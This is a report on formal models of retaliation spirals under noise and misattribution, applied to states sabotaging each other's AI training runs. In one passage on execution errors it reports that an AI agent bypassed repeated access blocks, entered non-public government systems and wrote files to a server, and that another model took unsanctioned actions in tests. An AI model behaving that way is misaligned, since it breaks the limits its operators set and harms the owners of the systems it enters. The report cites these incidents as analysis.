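# Formal models of retaliation spirals under noise and misattribution

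## Retaliation, deterrence and the kinds of error

A retaliation spiral is a series of attacks in which each side sees its own attacks as responses to the other's. Formal models of these spirals come from game theory and the study of international relations. Researchers use them to study whether a state that answers every attack in kind will keep the peace through fear of retaliation, or whether an accident will start an exchange that neither side wanted. Modellers call these accidents noise, meaning any error that makes what a side does, or appears to do, differ from what it intended. The same question arises in competition over AI, where Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, an arrangement they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

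Suppose a national laboratory is training a large model on tens of thousands of chips when the loss, a measure of the model's errors that should fall during training, suddenly rises. Engineers restart from the last saved copy and the spike disappears, but it returns the next day at a different point in the run. By evening the head of government wants to know whether a part has failed, whether the rival state has broken into the computers, or whether a third party has done so and would be glad for the rival to be blamed.

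The mundane explanation is usually right. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly this sequence at the Chinese company ByteDance. Engineers there started ten runs from the same saved copy. The loss spiked in the first two, stayed normal in the next two, and spiked again in several later ones at quite different steps. The cause was a defective processor that occasionally computed a wrong number without triggering an alarm, a fault called silent data corruption. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of such processors, and staff often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug that did not exist. Hardware failures caused over 66% of the interruptions when Meta (2025) trained its Llama 3 models. In the training run that Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes, the system repeated about 0.25% of steps on suspicion of silent corruption. Only 6% of those repeats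 found a real case, and that figure counts corruption without considering whether any of it was deliberate.

But sabotage can look like this too. In 2005 somebody built Fast16, a program that altered the results of simulated nuclear explosions, most likely in Iran. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, it replaced true readings with slightly lower ones so that engineers would think their design had failed. It also copied itself across the local network, so a second computer would have given the same false answer.

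Suppose sabotage causes one anomaly in a thousand, and a forensic test flags 99% of sabotage but also 1% of ordinary faults. Among 100,000 anomalies, the test would flag 99 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 faults. A government that retaliated after every positive result would therefore be wrong about 91% of the time, even though most people would call the test excellent.

### Deterrence by punishment

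Deterrence by punishment means preventing an attack by threatening to make the attacker pay for it afterwards. (Guards, backups and spare chips deter differently, by making the attack less likely to work.) The economist Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, gives the principle in a form that is easy to calculate with: a threat deters in proportion to the chance of punishment after a provocation minus the chance of punishment without one. Write *g* for what a rival gains by attacking and *c* for what the punishment would cost it. The rival expects punishment with probability *p* if it attacks and *q* if it does not. Attacking is worth *g* − *pc* and holding back is worth −*qc*, so the rival holds back when

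$$g < (p - q)\,c$$

When *c* is 10, a rival that is sure it will be punished if and only if it attacks will forgo any attack worth less than 10. If the rival thinks the defender will back down half the time, which is the familiar problem of credibility, *p* falls to 0.5 and the threat stops only attacks worth less than 5.

Poor forensics can do the same damage even when the defender always retaliates. Suppose it hits the true attacker only 70% of the time, and the rival faces a 20% chance of punishment for things it did not do. The threat is again worth (0.7 − 0.2) × 10 = 5. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) summarises the usual account of the attribution problem, which multiplies the penalty by the probability of correct attribution. This captures the fall in *p* but not the rise in *q* caused by wrongful blame. The rise in *q* matters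 because an innocent state that expects to be hit anyway has less reason to stay innocent.

Deterrence also depends on restraint. If the rival expects a strike whatever it does, *p* equals *q* and the threat gives it no reason to hold back, however severe the punishment. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this the assurance dilemma and illustrates it with the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme. Severe and believable threats can fail because the target does not trust the accompanying promise to spare it if it complies. Borrowing from Thomas Schelling, Pauly told Harvard's Belfer Center that "Stop or I'll shoot" has to imply that whoever stops will not get shot.

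Restraint matters most in the situation that produces a spiral. As Myerson points out, an adversary may strike to punish something it believes we did earlier and to keep its own threats believable. A credible promise of future restraint might then remove its motive without any threat, whereas more bluster would confirm its fears. He adds that powerful states have more trouble making such promises believable, and that voters tend to reward resolve and see reassurance as weakness. Much of the dispute between the deterrence and spiral models of conflict, which the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted, is about whether *p* is too low or *q* too high.

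Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, attributes the stability of nuclear deterrence partly to a clear red line, attacks that everyone can see coming, and certainty about who launched them. Covert sabotage of a training run may have none of these. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, warn that AI could make confident attribution impossible for some weapons, including sophisticated cyberattacks, and that nobody knows where states would draw their red lines around AI infrastructure.

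### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The inequality covers a single decision, but rivals face each other repeatedly. The standard model for this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, two states choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Here "cooperate" means only that a state refrains from attack in that period. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

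| | B refrains | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are conventionally labelled with letters: T = 5 is the temptation to attack a rival that holds back, R = 3 is the reward for mutual restraint, P = 1 is the punishment for mutual attack, and S = 0 is the payoff to the "sucker" who holds back and gets hit. If the game lasts one period, attacking gives the higher payoff whatever the other side does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0). Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each would get from mutual restraint. Modellers usually also require T + S to be less than 2R, which *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024) lists as a common assumption. Here 5 is less than 6, so two states get more in total by leaving each other alone than by taking turns to sabotage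 each other.

Restraint can be the better choice when the game may continue. The continuation probability, *w*, is the chance after any period that there will be another. The game lasts 1/(1 − *w*) periods on average, or ten when *w* = 0.9. Suppose the rival answers any attack by attacking in every later period. Permanent restraint then earns 3/(1 − *w*), while attacking earns 5 at once and 1 in each period after that, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint does at least as well when *w* is one half or more. At *w* = 0.9, restraint earns 30 and attacking earns 14, while at *w* = 0.3 restraint earns about 4.3 and attacking about 5.4.

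If a government racing to build advanced AI is convinced that one side will win within the year, its *w* is low and the threat of later retaliation hardly deters it. The harsh rule in the example is also flawed because it keeps the peace only as long as nobody errs. After one mistaken attack, the two sides fight for the rest of the game.

### Four kinds of error

The meaning of "noise" varies between models, and a remedy that works for one kind may do nothing for another. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use the term for random errors in carrying out a choice. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) derives its main results for errors of that sort and treats mistaken perception separately. Models of execution errors also differ in which actions can fail. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability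 in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), only intended cooperation can fail, while *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* also allows intended defection to fail.

An execution error is an attack that the attacking government did not intend. For example, an intelligence service might plant software in a rival's cluster only to watch, and a careless update might then corrupt the training run. AI agents make such errors easier to imagine. In June 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks, entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service and wrote files to an internal server. AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* attributes 17 unsanctioned actions during tests to Anthropic's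 model Mythos 5. These were company systems, and no state was attacking another. But if the same agent were in a military laboratory and the server in a rival's, the victim would see an intrusion like any other.

The remaining errors are errors of perception. Baliga and colleagues classify them and give a real case of each. A missed attack, which they call a "detection failure", is sabotage that the victim mistakes for bad luck. While the Stuxnet worm was wrecking Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or saboteurs at home. A false alarm is the reverse, as when a laboratory blames an enemy operation for a worn-out processor. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database to the FBI, but the party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to imitate Russians.

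In misattribution, a real attack is blamed on the wrong party. A third state might route its sabotage of the cluster through the rival's servers. Misattribution can also happen without an attempt to frame anyone. In 1998, American investigators at first traced intrusions into military networks to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

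An execution error is the only one of the four that leaves both sides with the same record of events. If the victim detects and traces the attack, both sides know that it happened and who made it, although only the attacker's government can know that it was a mistake. After a missed attack, the saboteur knows what happened and the victim does not, so the saboteur may conclude that it can attack without retaliation. After a false alarm, the accused state knows it did nothing, so the "reply" looks to it like an unprovoked first strike. Misattribution has the same effect on the accused, but a real attacker is also watching and has good reason to keep quiet.

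*Extortion under Uncertainty* (2014) shows how such disagreements can arise even when both players have cooperated. Each receives its own fallible signal of what the other did, so four combinations of belief are possible. Suppose each side independently sees a false attack in 5% of peaceful periods. Both then read events correctly 90.25% of the time, and both imagine an attack 0.25% of the time. In the other 9.5%, exactly one side believes it has been attacked, so nearly every error leaves the two governments disagreeing about who attacked first.

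### Persistence and growth

The response ratio is the average amount of new attack that one unit of attack provokes. An exchange dies out if the ratio is below 1, continues indefinitely at about the same level if it is exactly 1, and grows if it is above 1. If the ratio is 0.5, a mistaken attack of size 1 leads to replies of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and all the attacks, including the first, add up to 2. At 0.9, the exchange still dies out, but the total is 10. At 1.2, the tenth attack is about five times the size of the first.

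The prisoner's dilemma above can represent retaliation that persists but not retaliation that grows, because all attacks in it are the same size. Baliga and colleagues mention a related model of persistent conflict, in which a player cannot tell whether the other side or an earlier member of its own side started it. Fighting in that model comes in cycles, and a cycle ends when a player tries a peaceful move to see whether the other side cooperates.

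Retaliation can grow even when neither side wants to escalate. If two governments each try to match the harm they have suffered but overestimate it by 20%, each reply is 1.2 times as large as the attack it answers. When this ratio is below 1, each exchange dies down, but new errors keep starting others. With one false alarm per round and a ratio of 0.9, hostility settles at ten times the level that the false alarms alone would produce. An exchange that persists without growing ends only if one side leaves an attack unanswered. Limits on the size of replies can also slow an exchange that is growing.

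### What each kind of evidence can show

Deduction shows what follows from a model's assumptions, such as the threshold of one half for *w*, but not whether any government has the assumed payoffs. Simulation, including computer tournaments in which programs play the repeated game against one another, can handle mixtures of strategies too complex to solve algebraically, but which strategy wins a tournament depends on which others are entered. Wu and Axelrod combined tournaments, simulation and theory to study a single question, which guards against the quirks of any one method but not against a flaw in the game they all use.

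Laboratory experiments have real people play the game and vary one condition at a time, so they can establish cause, such as whether adding noise makes players forgive more. But the players risk only small sums of money and don't answer to a cabinet. Event data are dated records of who did what to whom, coded from news or archives and scored for hostility. They cover actual states and can be used to estimate the response ratio. But two states may both be reacting to some outside event, and coders can score only what became known.

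Wargames are the only way to watch people handle a crisis that has never occurred, such as an attack on a rival's data centre. They can reveal arguments and options that a modeller overlooked, but they are poor evidence of how often real leaders would choose each option, because the players won't suffer the consequences and the designer wrote the scenario.

Case histories can show what officials believed at the time and why, which matters a great deal for studying error. But they are few and cover only operations that came to light. Fast16, for example, dates from 2005, but researchers worked out what it did only in 2026. Sabotage still mistaken for a hardware fault appears in neither the case histories nor the event data, so both probably undercount missed attacks.

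## Theory: tit-for-tat after a mistake, and what generosity repairs

A threat of permanent punishment keeps the peace only until someone makes a mistake, so theorists have looked for punishments that can end. The best known is tit-for-tat, in which a state refrains from attacking in the first period and then copies whatever the other side did in the period before. Each attack brings one attack in return, and the other side goes back to restraint after the attacker does. The rule became famous by winning a computer tournament in 1980.

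### When tit-for-tat deters

Suppose first that nobody makes mistakes, and keep the payoffs used so far (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). Attacking in every period earns a rival the same against tit-for-tat as against permanent punishment, so it pays only if the continuation probability *w* is below one half. But tit-for-tat leaves open a cheaper option. The rival can raid: attack once, refrain in the next period while it takes the reply, and then enjoy peace again. The raid gains it 2 now (5 instead of 3) and costs it 3 in the next period (0 instead of 3). That next period arrives only with probability *w*, so raiding fails to pay when 3*w* is at least 2. In general, tit-for-tat deters if

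$$w \ge \max\left\{\frac{T-R}{R-S},\ \frac{T-R}{T-P}\right\} = \max\left\{\tfrac{2}{3},\ \tfrac{1}{2}\right\} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

So tit-for-tat deters raids only if the rivalry lasts at least three periods on average, while permanent punishment needs only two. At *w* = 0.6, for example, permanent punishment holds the rival back, but a rival that raids a tit-for-tat player gains 2 and loses only 1.8. Tit-for-tat is the weaker deterrent because its punishment ends, so the raider can restore peace by accepting one bad period.

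The threat to retaliate is also usually not worth carrying out. Suppose a state has just been attacked and expects the other side to keep playing tit-for-tat. If it replies, the two will take turns attacking, and it will earn 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − *w*²). If it lets the attack pass, both sides will refrain from then on, and it will earn 3 each period, which is worth 3/(1 − *w*). Letting it pass is better whenever *w* is above 2/3, which is true of nearly every game long enough for tit-for-tat to deter. Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, makes the same point for a game that never ends, where replying yields 2.5 per period and forgiving yields 3, and calls this the strategy's "fatal weakness". A government that follows tit-for-tat must therefore reply from habit or for the sake of an audience outside the game.

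### One mistake, then a second

In the trace below, A and B both play tit-for-tat, but A attacks by accident in period 4 and B does so in period 8.

| Period | A | B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | refrains | refrains | Each copies the other's restraint |
| 4 | attacks | refrains | A's mistake |
| 5 | refrains | attacks | B copies A's attack, A copies B's restraint |
| 6 | attacks | refrains | A copies B's attack |
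| 7 | refrains | attacks | B copies A's attack |
| 8 | attacks | attacks | A copies B's attack, B attacks by mistake |
| 9 onwards | attacks | attacks | Each copies the other's attack |

Between periods 4 and 7 each side averages 2.5, a modest loss. From period 8 each gets 1, although neither government chose to start a conflict. The second mistake could just as well have restored peace. If A's planned attack in period 8 had not gone ahead, perhaps because an order was lost, both sides would have refrained in that period and continued to do so.

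A false alarm produces the same pattern as an accidental attack, because tit-for-tat looks only at what the other side seems to have done. If B wrongly believes in period 4 that A has just hit it, B attacks in period 5 and A replies in period 6. A missed attack works the other way. The victim, seeing nothing to answer, refrains, and an exchange of alternating blows stops. (The kinds of error do come apart for contrite tit-for-tat, which accepts punishment for its own mistakes and so has to know whose mistake it was.)

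The trace understates the harm a mistake does under tit-for-tat, because it has both sides choosing at the same moment, whereas a government that suffers sabotage usually replies weeks or months later. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) compares the simultaneous game with one in which the players take turns. When they take turns, one mistaken attack by A makes B attack on the next turn, which makes A attack on the turn after that, leaving no peaceful turns in between. Both players get the punishment payoff of 1 straight away, without a second mistake.

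### Why a tiny error rate is enough

The long-run damage can be worked out with a Markov chain, a process in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state. The two players can be at peace, in a one-sided period (one attacks while the other refrains), or in mutual attack. Let each move come out as the opposite of what its government intended with a small probability ε. The chances of moving from each state to the next are then:

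| From | To peace | To a one-sided period | To mutual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peace** | (1 − ε)² | 2ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
| **One-sided period** | ε(1 − ε) | 1 − 2ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) |
| **Mutual attack** | ε² | 2ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |

In the long run, for any nonzero ε, the pair spends a quarter of its time at peace, half in one-sided periods and a quarter in mutual attack. These shares stay constant because moves between any two of these states are equally frequent in both directions. The pair moves from peace to a one-sided period with frequency ¼ × 2ε(1 − ε) and back with frequency ½ × ε(1 − ε), which are equal. Moves between one-sided periods and mutual attack also balance, as do the rare direct moves between peace and mutual attack.

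Each side therefore attacks half the time. Its average payoff is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both governments chose by coin toss. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even arbitrarily low noise reduces performance to this level. Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat*, later checked the result by simulating 500-turn matches at many noise levels. Tit-for-tat scored about as well against itself as against an opponent that moved at random.

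It is easy to take too much from this. The error rate drops out of the long-run average, but it still sets how quickly the pair gets there. If both sides begin at peace, the share of restraint after *n* further periods is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2\varepsilon)^n$$

With a 1% error rate, restraint takes about 34 periods to fall from 100% to 75%, halfway to 50%, and is still at 57% after 100 periods. With a 0.1% error rate, the fall to 75% takes about 346 periods. In a game with *w* = 0.9, which lasts ten periods on average, the 1% rate leaves restraint at about 92% overall. Sigmund notes that letting the error rate shrink to zero before the game grows endless gives a different answer from taking the two limits in the opposite order. Molander's collapse applies to long rivalries. In a short race, most pairs of tit-for-tat players would never make a mistake, though an unlucky pair could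 spend the rest of the race retaliating after one.

The figure of 50% also assumes that accidental attacks and accidental restraint are equally likely. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's*, let the two rates differ. Write ρ for the chance that intended restraint turns into an attack, divided by the chance that an intended attack turns into restraint. When both rates are positive, the long-run payoff is

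$$F(\rho) = \frac{P\rho^2 + (S+T)\rho + R}{(1+\rho)^2}$$

At ρ = 1 this gives 2.25 again. If accidental attacks are nine times as common as accidental restraint, the payoff falls to 1.29, and if accidental restraint is nine times as common, it rises to 2.89. So however rare errors are, the payoff can lie anywhere between 1 and 3, depending on the ratio of the two kinds. Sigmund shows that if accidents can only turn restraint into attack, two tit-for-tat players end up attacking each other in every period, because no accidental restraint occurs to break the pattern.

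In sabotage, errors could either increase or reduce retaliation. Software that escapes its operators' control can cause accidental attacks, and false alarms can provoke retaliation for attacks that never happened. But covert operations also fail, and a victim that doesn't recognize a real attack, as Iran didn't at first with Stuxnet, does not retaliate.

### How much to forgive

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. Generous tit-for-tat always answers restraint with restraint, but after an attack it refrains anyway with a fixed probability *q*. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund later arrived at the same strategy and gave it its name. Forgiveness ends exchanges that nobody wanted, so two generous players would like *q* to be high. A hostile rival would like that too, which sets the limit:

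$$q = \min\left\{1-\frac{T-R}{R-S},\ \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right\}$$

The first term deals with the raider. An attack gains it T − R = 2. If it then refrains for a period, it takes a reply with probability 1 − *q*, and the reply costs it R − S = 3. In a long game raiding stops paying when 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, so *q* can be no more than 1/3. The second term deals with a rival that attacks in every period. The defender forgives it a share *q* of the time, which gives it 5, and hits back otherwise, which gives it 1. Its average is 1 + 4*q*, and that stays at or below the 3 it would earn from peace as long as *q* is at most 1/2. The raider is the harder of the two to deter, so the limit is 1/3. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives 25% for the same payoffs, but that looks like a slip, because the formula it prints also comes to one third.)

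A state can forgive a smaller share of attacks if the rivalry may end soon, because the reply then arrives only with probability *w*. The first condition becomes 3*w*(1 − *q*) ≥ 2, so a state can forgive at most about 26% of attacks at *w* = 0.9 and none at *w* = 2/3.

Suppose a state that means to refrain attacks by mistake 1% of the time, and both sides forgive one attack in three. Sigmund's formula for how often such a state refrains against an opponent with the same strategy is *q*/(1 − *p* + *q*), where *p* is the chance of refraining after the other side has refrained and *q* is the chance of refraining after it has attacked. With *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 1/3, each side refrains 97% of the time. The average payoff recovers to about 2.97, compared with 2.25 for strict tit-for-tat with errors in both directions.

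Counting the attacks each mistake produces gives the same number. Each attack draws a reply with probability 2/3, so a single mistake produces on average 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + ... = 3 attacks, or 1/*q*. If each state makes a mistake in 1% of periods, then about 3% of moves are attacks. But a third of mistakes get no reply, while about 13% start exchanges of more than five attacks.

A state can get most of the benefit without going all the way to the limit. The table is for a long game with the same 1% error rate. The last column shows what a rival would earn by alternating attack and restraint, and a figure above 3 means the rival would earn more by raiding than by keeping the peace.

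| Share of attacks forgiven | Attacks per mistake | How often each side refrains | Raider's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 91% | 2.65 |
| 20% | 5 | 95% | 2.80 |
| 33% | 3 | 97% | 3.00 |
| 50% | 2 | 98% | 3.25 |

Moving from 20% to 33% increases restraint by two percentage points but leaves no margin against raiders. Unless a government is very sure of the payoffs, 20% looks like the better choice.

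Núñez Rodríguez and Neves model a population in which players copy whichever strategy is doing well. Some players always attack, some follow tit-for-tat almost exactly, and some are generous. They prove that, from some starting mixtures, the generous players take over the whole population, provided that they are not too forgiving. With payoffs like the ones used here, somewhat more forgiving players can still survive, but only alongside near-tit-for-tat players. Sigmund writes that generous tit-for-tat "on its own can never beat" permanent attackers. In his account, stricter players have to drive out the attackers first, and generous players then replace the stricter ones.

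An alternative to forgiveness is win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and changes it after a bad one (1 or 0). If one of two such players attacks by mistake, both attack in the next period and both refrain in the one after. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* reports that the strategy outperforms generous tit-for-tat but is vulnerable to players who always attack, because it refrains from attacking them every second period. With the payoffs used here, an attack followed by one period of mutual punishment also earns 5 + 1, the same as two periods of peace, so any chance that the game ends in between makes the attack worthwhile. The strategy also requires a government that has just attacked by accident to attack again on purpose, and it is hard to imagine the victim seeing that as a step towards peace.

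### The response ratio

A model in which attacks vary in size, and victims can miss them or blame the wrong state, has to be of a different kind from the prisoner's dilemma. This report uses its own deliberately crude model, described below. The closest published idea is a quantity in Sigmund that measures how strongly a player reacts to the other's last move. It is the chance of restraint after restraint minus the chance of restraint after an attack.

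Let *d* be the chance that the victim detects an attack, *b* the chance that it then blames the right rival, and *s* the average size of its reply relative to the attack, counting a decision to let the matter go as a reply of size zero. The response ratio is their product:

$$m = d \times b \times s$$

Generous tit-for-tat with perfect information has *d* = *b* = 1 and *s* = 2/3, so *m* is 2/3. If *m* is below 1, a mistaken attack of size 1 and all the replies that follow it add up to 1/(1 − *m*). If false alarms add *f* units of unprovoked attack by each side every period, the level of attack, *H*, settles where *H* = *f* + *mH*, so *H* = *f*/(1 − *m*). The table uses *f* = 0.05, or one false alarm per side every twenty periods.

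| *m* | Tenth attack | First ten attacks together | Whole exchange | Level that false alarms sustain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 6.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 2.4 | 15.9 | no limit | none; it keeps growing |

Governments in the middle of an exchange would find it hard to tell the last two rows apart. After three attacks the running totals are 2.7 and 3.3, a difference too small to detect in any realistic estimate of damage, yet one exchange is fading and the other doubles in intensity about every seven attacks. Small changes in *m* also matter far more when *m* is near 1. Cutting *m* from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the eventual total from 10 to 5, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the total only from 2 to about 1.7.

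Better intelligence can make retaliation escalate, because undetected attacks go unanswered, which has the same effect as forgiving them. Suppose a state detects 80% of attacks, correctly blames the rival for 90% of those, and replies with 1.25 times the force. On average, its ratio of force returned to force received is 0.9, and exchanges die out. If new sensors let it detect every attack while its policy stays the same, the ratio rises to about 1.13 and exchanges grow.

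The two sides need not have the same ratio. If A's is *m*<sub>A</sub> and B's is *m*<sub>B</sub>, an attack comes back multiplied by *m*<sub>A</sub>*m*<sub>B</sub> after each has replied once, so the exchange dies out if that product is below 1. Sigmund derives the same rule for his own measure, in which the two players' reactions multiply over each pair of rounds. Suppose A hits back with 1.5 times the force and B with half. The product is 0.75, so the exchange shrinks by a quarter with every full round of replies. One restrained government can therefore contain another that overreacts, but a mistake still does considerable damage. An accidental one-unit attack by B leads to 10 units in total, including the first.

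The model leaves out a lot. It holds *m* constant, though a government might tire of an exchange or lose patience with it. Because it deals in averages, a ratio below 1 guarantees that the exchange will end, but not that it will end soon. The model also assumes that nobody runs out of weapons, and it ignores any reply that hits the wrong country, though that country would probably hit back. Finally, it assumes a steady rate of false alarms, though analysts on edge after an attack would surely see more of them. That would make *f* rise with *H*, so this last omission makes the model too optimistic.

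### Does forgiveness invite probing?

One objection to generosity is that a rival will notice and exploit it. If a government lets a third of attacks go unanswered, a rival could launch a small one, call it an accident if caught, and try again the next month. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds that noise makes forgiveness essential, but that others exploit it where cooperation brings too little benefit or where exploiters already dominate.

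Within the model, the limit on *q* fully answers the complaint. A prober that gets away with one attack in three is still punished for the other two, and at *q* = 1/3 the punishment exactly cancels its gains. At any lower *q*, probing lowers its score. But the forgiveness has to be unpredictable. Tit-for-two-tats, which hits back only after two attacks in a row, forgives every isolated attack, so a rival that attacks in every second period earns 5 and 3 in turn, an average of 4. A government that always excuses the first incident of the year can be exploited in the same way.

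The defender must also count attacks it misses or cannot trace as forgiven, since the attacker goes unpunished either way. If it detects and correctly attributes 80% of attacks, it can deliberately forgive only about one in six of those before it reaches the limit. If it catches fewer than two thirds, even replying in kind every time is too little. Very frequent errors undermine the case for generosity altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that as the error rate approaches one half, tit-for-tat turns into random play, and the best response to random play is to attack.

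The limit does not protect against a wrong estimate of the payoffs. Suppose a defender believes that the temptation T is 5 and forgives a third of attacks, but the rival values a successful attack at 5.5. The correct limit is then one sixth, and the rival will raid because it can average 3.25 by doing so.

In a long rivalry, the response ratio *m* must be at least (T − R)/(R − S) to deter attacks and below 1 for mistakes to die out. With the standard payoffs, this window runs from 2/3 to 1, so when both sides make deterrent threats, each mistake leads to at least three units of attack. The window narrows as attacks become more tempting, and the minimum rises to 6 units per mistake at T = 5.5 and 30 at T = 5.9. The other side's behaviour can also close the window. If A replies with 1.5 times the force, B must keep its own ratio below 2/3 for exchanges to end, but a ratio below 2/3 no longer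 deters A.

A race in which only the lead counts is the worst case. Setting the rival back a month then helps a player as much as losing a month hurts it, so T − R equals R − S, and any reply large enough to deter is also large enough to keep a mistake going forever. The usual assumption that T + S is less than 2R rules this case out. States competing over AI come closer to this case the more they believe that the winner will take everything.

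## Theory: contrition, and why it needs agreement on who erred

Generous tit-for-tat forgives at random, so a deliberate attack is as likely to go unanswered as an accident. Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden described in 1986, answers every unprovoked attack, but a state that has attacked by mistake does not hit back when the other side retaliates. To follow the rule, a state has to know which attacks were provoked, and false alarms make that hard.

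### Standing

Contrite tit-for-tat tracks each side's standing, which is either good or bad. Both sides start in good standing. Under the rules in Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, a state that refrains from attacking always has good standing afterwards. An attack leaves the attacker in bad standing unless the attacker had good standing and the other side did not, in which case the attack is a justified reply. The strategy attacks only when its own standing is good and the other side's is bad.

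Suppose both sides follow the strategy and A attacks by accident in period 2.

| Period | A | B | Standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refrains | refrains | both good |
| 2 | attacks by accident | refrains | A bad, B good |
| 3 | refrains and takes the reply | attacks | both good |
| 4 onwards | refrains | refrains | both good |

The mistake leads to two attacks, counting the accident. Generous tit-for-tat averages at least three if it retaliates often enough to deter raiders. Over periods 2 and 3, each side earns 5, one less than it would have earned at peace.

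Contrition also deters deliberate attacks whenever ordinary tit-for-tat would, at *w* of 2/3 or more, because it never forgives them. Unlike tit-for-tat's threat, its threat to retaliate is worth carrying out, because the victim earns 5 by retaliating and 3 by letting the attack pass, and peace follows either way. The offender also does better by accepting retaliation if *w* is above 1/3, because fighting back would earn it 1 instead of 0 but delay the return to peace by a period.

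Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that a strategy can be evolutionarily stable if there is always some chance of a mistake and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Evolutionarily stable means that no other strategy can spread among players who use it. A modified tit-for-tat meets this condition, but so does attacking in every period. The result therefore shows that contrition can last, not that rivals will come to adopt it.

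The penalty can last for more than one reply. FAO's *Co-operation and limited rationality* describes Sugden's variants, in which an offender regains good standing only after two, three or more periods of restraint, with the other side free to attack throughout. The number is a matter of convention. It has to be high enough to deter deliberate attacks, but if it is too high the offender will keep fighting instead of trying to regain good standing. With the payoffs used here, an offender will accept *r* replies only if *w*<sup>*r*</sup> is at least 1/3. It accepts fewer when *w* is low because good standing is worth less to a government that expects the race to end soon. At *w* = 0.9 it would accept up to ten. At *w* = 0.6 one reply is too weak to deter, but two are enough and the offender will still accept them. At *w* = 0.5 no number works, because one reply is too weak and the offender would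 refuse two.

Standing depends on what a state did, regardless of intent. During the Kosovo war in 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, and the US government blamed an outdated map. Under contrite tit-for-tat, China would not have to decide whether to believe that explanation, because an accident and a deliberate attack carry the same penalty and the two governments would only have to agree on who dropped the bombs.

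### The feud returns after a false alarm

Now suppose that A does nothing in period 2, but B believes that A attacked. From then on, the two governments keep different records.

| Period | A | B | Standing in A's record | Standing in B's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | refrains | refrains, but sees an attack | both good | A bad |
| 3 | refrains | attacks | B bad | both good |
| 4 | attacks | refrains | both good | A bad |
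| 5 | refrains | attacks | B bad | both good |

In its own record, each side is in good standing throughout. B thinks it punished A in period 3 and that A then attacked again without cause. A thinks B struck first and that its own attack in period 4 was a justified reply. Neither has anything to be contrite about, so the exchange continues as it would under ordinary tit-for-tat. Boerlijst and colleagues find the same average payoff, (T + S)/2, or 2.5.

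A second false alarm can make this worse. If B also misreads A's restraint in period 5, B still counts A as an offender in period 6 and attacks again, while A attacks to punish B for period 5. Each government's record then shows the other as an offender and its own attack as justified, so both attack in every later period until another error interrupts them. Misattribution starts a feud in the same way, because B is sure that A attacked when A did nothing. An accidental attack that B fails to detect is harmless, since A refrains in the next period anyway and waits for a reply that never comes.

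An accident can also have the effect of a false alarm if the government that caused it never learns of it. If A's intelligence service corrupts B's training run with a careless update and A's leaders do not hear of it, they will take B's reply for a first strike. Boerlijst and colleagues consider a player less likely to misread its own move than the other side's. That is reasonable for one person playing a game, but less so for a government with several secret agencies or thousands of AI agents.

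The two sides may agree on every event and still disagree about standing. Herrera and Kydd (2023), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, note that nobody seriously disputes the order of events in 1914. But the Allies counted the German invasion of Belgium as the act that started the war, while Germany counted the Russian mobilisation. Governments could disagree in the same way about software planted in a rival's cluster only to monitor it, if one regards it as ordinary espionage and the other as the first stage of an attack.

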